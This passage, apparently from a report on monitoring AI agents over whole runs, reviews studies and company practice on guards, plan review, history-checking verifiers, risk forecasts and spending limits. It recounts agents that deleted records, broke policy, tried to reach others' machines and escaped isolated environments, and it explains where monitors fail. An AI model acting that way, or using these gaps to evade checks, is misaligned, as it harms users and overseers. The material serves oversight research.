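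An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, at 10 kilobytes each, produces less than four gigabytes of records a year, which is easy to store. Comparing the actions is much harder, because 1,000 actions form 499,500 pairs, and a year's 365,000 actions form about 67 billion.

Most of those pairs are unrelated, but some will look connected by chance. If one unrelated pair in 100,000 looks like part of a scheme, the overseer will find about five false connections in a day's record and more than 660,000 in a year's. Each could lead to an accusation against someone who, like the baker, merely did something similar every week.

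The overseer can avoid most of these comparisons by grouping actions differently for each requirement. It can count spending by account and month across all copies of the agent, favours by supplier, and disclosures by the person they concern. It can look for split purchases only among orders for the same task. These records are small, but a scheme spread across several tasks and suppliers may not show up in any of them, so the overseer has to decide which harms are serious enough to justify a wider search.

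## Oversight of whole runs and what it costs

Once an overseer has decided which actions to judge together, a person or model still has to judge them well and early enough to act on the result. Several research teams have tried to measure how well models do this, mostly in small tests. The models judged single actions against what was on the screen, judged plans before the agent started, reread the history before every tool call, or predicted from the run so far whether a violation was coming.

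### Good marks on single actions, little change in whole tasks

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested the same guard, a model that can block an agent's proposed actions, on single actions and on whole tasks. For the single-action test, they collected 324 actions that an agent might take on a desktop computer, and people labelled each one as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The guard saw the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, but none of the earlier actions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, labelling 79.9% of the actions correctly, compared with 63.3% for GPT 5.1 and 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

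For the second test, the researchers took 40 ordinary tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete, and turned them into 45 by adding hazards to the computer without changing the instructions. In one task, a user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser's history now also lists other sites. Deleting everything completes the task but also destroys records the user didn't ask it to delete.

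Without a guard, the agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini reviewing every action, it again completed 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell only to 15. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

In the single-action test, Gemini caught about 69% of the unsafe actions, calculated from the precision and F1 score that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan report. At that rate it would have prevented about 12 of the 17 unsafe completions, but it prevented only two. Much of the gap is explained by the 324 actions coming from different kinds of run. Gemini labelled every action from ordinary runs correctly, but only half of the 58 from tasks with added hazards. A guard that allowed everything would have been right slightly more often on those 58, because 31 were acceptable.

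A guard's overall accuracy on single actions was therefore a poor predictor of its effect on whole tasks, and its accuracy on actions from similar tasks was a better one. Only one guard was tested on whole tasks, so it is unclear how well accuracy on single actions usually predicts the effect on whole tasks.

Most of these failures also seem to be mistakes about a single action, not harm from combining safe ones. Deleting the whole history, for example, is unacceptable by itself to anyone who knows what is in it. The hazards that misled the agent also misled the guard, although a different company had built the guard. This fits the evidence that AI reviewers share many of their errors.

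### Judging a plan before the agent starts

Reviewing a plan lets the overseer judge many actions together before any of them happens. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper for a 2026 symposium of the AI society AAAI, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues studied systems in which one model divides a request into three subtasks and hands them to other agents. They wrote 14 scenarios from finance, security and human resources. Classifiers from six families passed every subtask, yet 10 of the 14 plans (71%) broke the company's policy. One plan was to retrieve customer records, reformat them and publish them to an outside workspace, but it did not provide for the data-protection approval that the policy required.

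They tested a remedy in which a second model reads the whole plan and fixed rules trace where the data would go. It flagged all 10 plans and raised no false alarms. But the study counted a plan as a confirmed violation only if that same model had judged it unsafe, so the perfect detection rate was largely guaranteed. The false-alarm test covered only eight harmless requests, and zero false alarms in eight is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 31%.

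The team designed the requests to produce plans of this kind, so the 71% is not a rate for ordinary office requests either. Even for similar requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%, because the team tested only 14 scenarios. A weaker planning model produced violating plans in 5 of the scenarios (36%), compared with 10 for the stronger model. Better planners might overstep more often because they fill in more steps, but with so few scenarios the difference might also be chance.

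Ahad and colleagues prove that improving a classifier that judges subtasks one at a time cannot close the gap. This follows almost directly from their definitions, since a classifier that correctly labels each subtask safe will block none of them. A check that keeps a record of earlier subtasks could still block the last one, just as it could block outside email after an agent has opened a confidential file.

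Plan review also covers only what is in the plan. An agent that works for hours will run into problems such as sold-out suppliers and broken links, and it will change its plan to deal with them. The overseer then has to review each change or rely on some other check for the rest of the run.

### Rereading the history before every call

A check that rereads the run before each action can follow such changes. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds one to SafeScientist, an existing AI system that proposes experiments, runs them and writes up the results. Before each tool call, a verifier reads all the earlier calls, then allows, changes or blocks the new one. A separate record carries warnings from one stage of the research to the next, so a concern about the original idea is still visible when the agent picks its tools.

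In one biology task, the agent searched a database on a pathogen, looked up its drug resistance, and then requested a prediction of a protein's structure. SafeScientist's own monitor had approved each call, but the verifier blocked the third and suggested working with a harmless organism.

The team found 80 chains of calls like this one, in which the old monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole chain unsafe. The verifier caught 63 of them (78.8%). The old monitor caught none of them by definition, so its overall record is a fairer baseline. With the same underlying model, the rate of safe tool calls was 78.1% for SafeScientist and 92.5% for the full new system. Adding only the verifier raised the rate to 89.7%, while adding only the record of warnings raised it to 79.2%, so most of the improvement came from reading the earlier calls.

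The verifier caught 15 of 18 unsafe chains in biology but only 9 of 14 in information science. Swaminathan and colleagues suspect that it detects the steps of a dangerous synthesis better than those of a data leak. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it would matter to companies, whose agents mostly handle data.

All these figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement. In an informal check of 60 tasks, its scores correlated with human scores at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science. Because the benchmark consists of risky tasks, it can't measure how often the verifier would interrupt ordinary research. The added reviews lengthened each run by 37% to 44%.

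### Forecasting a violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori, who defined safety drift, also built a monitor to forecast it. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated). They used 285 recorded runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from any given level to any other in one step.

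If P is the table of these chances, the chance of a violation within h steps is the entry of Pʰ for the current level and "violated". For example, an agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying where it is, and a 13% chance of rising to the elevated level, where the chance of a violation is 7% per step. Its chance of a violation within two steps is

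0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

and within five steps it is about 46%. The monitor uses a separate table for each of four kinds of task and raises an alarm when the forecast passes a threshold.

In a test on 72 further runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step in isolation caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms. When it could also see the last three actions, it caught 22 violations and raised 16 false alarms.

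The comparison makes the forecast look better than it is, because the type of task alone predicted the outcome of nearly every run. Of the 357 runs Dhodapkar and Pishori collected, all 100 that involved research and communication ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 that involved handling data. In system administration and debugging, only 6 of 157 did. Without examining any actions, a rule that flagged every run of the first two types and no others would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raised false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor caught 95% of violations and raised false alarms in 12% of safe runs.

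The labels are another weakness, since most of them came from the same rules that the monitor uses. Those rules flag any email the agent sends after opening sensitive data, regardless of what the email contains. An agent that read a confidential file and then emailed a restaurant to book a table would count as a violator.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar forecast to decide when to interrupt an agent. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each minute away is harmless on its own, but the risk grows. A monitor estimates the chance that the run will stay safe. If that estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or warns it and lets it reconsider. The researchers tested both responses in simulated homes.

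| What the monitor does | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent if its chance of staying safe falls below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent if its chance of staying safe falls below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent if its chance of staying safe falls below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Per 100 runs, stopping the agent at the 90% threshold prevents 38 unsafe runs and reduces the number of completed runs by 49. Warning it at the same threshold prevents about 27 unsafe runs and reduces completed runs by about 12. The warning seems better for most household jobs, but it leaves the decision to the agent. If the potential harm is a fire, an overseer might reasonably choose to stop the agent and accept the lost work. Stopping a robot also has to be safe in itself, and it is unsafe if the stove is left on.

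Wang and colleagues also ran the monitor on a simulated self-driving car. It predicted one collision 38.66 seconds ahead, but at a threshold that also flagged every safe drive. At a threshold that produced no false alarms in six safe scenarios, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. Since the check takes about a tenth of a second, the shortest warning would have arrived too late to use. The team estimated the chances from 30 runs per task or driving scenario, which they acknowledge is far too few for the paper's mathematical guarantees.

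### Monitoring at OpenAI

After the incidents it reported in July 2026, OpenAI introduced a trajectory monitor that reads a run as it develops. If the model seems to be getting round a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and ask the user whether to go on. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and that everything they missed was of low severity.

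OpenAI gives no numbers, and it changed the model's training as well as the monitoring, so the replay doesn't isolate the monitor's contribution. The model also may not repeat its old behaviour in a replay. The rating of two of the missed actions depends on how "severity" is defined. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before doing any damage. In the other, it tried without good reason to get into machines that belonged to other employees, and failed. A scale based on actual harm rates both as minor, although only luck prevented damage in the first case and the second was illegitimate whatever its effects.

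OpenAI described a larger system on 29 October. According to NDTV Profit, it has four layers, with the cheapest first:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They also pass on a random 5% of the activity they consider harmless, in case they have missed something.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigating agent reads the rest of the record and reconstructs what happened.
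4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the record with network logs and other outside evidence, then decides whether to alert a person.

The company sends its most advanced training runs and its employees' use of its programming agent directly to the reviewing model, bypassing the classifiers. The last layer's outside evidence matters because some harmful runs look the same from inside as harmless ones, as Wu and colleagues proved.

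OpenAI tested this system by replaying the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI reconstructed the incident itself after studying it closely, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be.

A case from September is better evidence, because it happened during a live training run. A model found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But one detected breach doesn't show how many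 the system misses, and neither news report gives a false alarm rate.

The monitoring mostly runs alongside the agent without delaying it. Training therefore doesn't have to wait for investigations, but an agent may have acted by the time anyone objects. OpenAI also leaves the training reward unchanged when a monitor flags something, because punishing a model for visible misconduct might teach it to hide the misconduct. As a result, training continues to reward behaviour that a monitor has flagged.

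OpenAI monitors only some external uses of its strongest models and doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own staff. Where the system supports it, the monitor pauses the conversation and leaves the user to review the case. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. This protects customers' privacy, but the user reviewing a flagged case may be the one misusing the agent.

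### What people find when they check the alarms

Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for businesses, had reviewers examine 610 sessions of its own internal agent use that a trajectory monitor had flagged. These are the company's own figures:

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
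| Needs more context | 26 |

About 92% of the alarms were false, 3.4% were confirmed detections, and the rest were unresolved. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing all the alarms would have taken the company about 102 hours and confirmed 21 cases, or nearly five hours per confirmed case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the 21 cases were, and some were attempts that other safeguards had already blocked.

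Snowflake warns against reading these numbers as the monitor's accuracy in everyday use, since the monitor chose the sessions. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the numbers how many violations it missed. The monitor was built mainly to find people misusing agents, though some of the confirmed cases involved agents that went beyond what the user had asked.

Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Reviewers could settle these cases only by finding out who had requested the work and whether that person had the authority to request it. A longer record of the agent's actions helps only if it includes this information. Snowflake now plans to show reviewers the ownership, authorisation and scope of the request before an alarm is escalated.

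### Limits on what an agent can do before the review

Reading a whole run takes time. OpenAI is moving toward reviewing its most sensitive work at least every 30 minutes, and its most urgent alerts typically reach a person within another 15 minutes. An agent that went wrong just after one review could therefore continue for about 45 minutes. If the purchasing agent placed one $900 order a minute, it would spend $40,500 in that time.

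A running limit solves this problem without a faster reviewer, because the budget check stops the agent at $5,000 however slow the monitor is. Limits can also slow actions that have no natural budget. If an agent may send at most four emails to outsiders in any hour, a 45-minute delay in review lets through at most four bad emails.

Making actions reversible gives the reviewer more time. If suppliers accept cancellations for 24 hours, a review every evening is soon enough to catch a mistaken furniture order. The company can also hold each outgoing email for an hour, although that is a long wait for a customer who needs an answer. Neither measure helps once the agent has disclosed information, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

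Overseers need to check actions that nobody can undo or delay before the agent takes them. Singapore's guidance for companies recommends human approval at such points, and approvers will judge better if they can also see what the agent did earlier in the run. Someone asked to approve an email with an attachment, for example, should also learn that the agent opened a confidential file ten minutes earlier. The approver can then consider the run as a whole while it is still possible to prevent harm. Reviewing only irreversible actions also takes less attention, because a run of 1,000 actions may contain only ten of them.

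It is hard to know which ten. A payment is easy to recognise, but a programming agent's command may delete a temporary file or the only copy of a database. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that their monitor, which treats all such commands alike, sometimes overestimates the risk of harmless ones. An overseer can run doubtful commands on a copy of the system first, or send them to a person, which means more interruptions.

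Long records are also harder to review. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and a model that reviews long runs may have the same trouble. Snowflake's monitor cuts long sessions into overlapping pieces and combines the results. This keeps each piece readable but recreates the composition problem within the monitor, since two pieces can each look harmless even when the sequence connecting them does not. Passing a short summary from piece to piece, such as which confidential files the agent has opened and which of its requests were refused, can reduce this risk.

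### Matching oversight to failures

An overseer will usually need several of these methods at once. For instance, a budget check can't be used to detect a hidden reason for an offer, and comparing runs doesn't stop a payment.

| Failure | Oversight that can prevent or detect it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The check misjudges a single action | Reviewers whose errors differ, approval before irreversible actions, and ways to undo the rest | Mistakes that all the reviewers share |
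| Effects add up past a known limit | A running total that includes commitments | Actions that bypass the check, and harm within the limit |
| Small harms add up without a sharp limit | A cap on something countable, set beforehand and revised at fixed times | Harm that the count doesn't reflect |
| Routine actions form a harmful sequence | Review of the plan, or a check that reads the history before each action | Departures from the plan, and sequences the reviewer doesn't recognise |
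| The agent keeps trying after a refusal | A monitor that remembers refusals and can pause the run | Whatever the agent does before the monitor reacts |
| Training rewards a harmful series of steps | Rewards based on an overseer's approval of each step, as in MONA | Consequences the overseer doesn't foresee |
| A hidden reason influences a permitted choice | Comparison across runs, or keeping the reason from the agent | Influences that nobody thought to vary or remove |
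| A scheme extends over several runs, tasks or accounts | A safety record that carries over, supplemented by outside evidence | Parts that no shared record connects |
| Agents that are safe alone cause harm together | An assessment of what the group can do, and control of the channels between its members | Unknown channels, and harm from agents that fail to coordinate |
| The agent goes beyond its authority or acts after it has ended | An up-to-date mandate, with its purpose and conditions, that the check consults before each action | Situations that the mandate doesn't cover |
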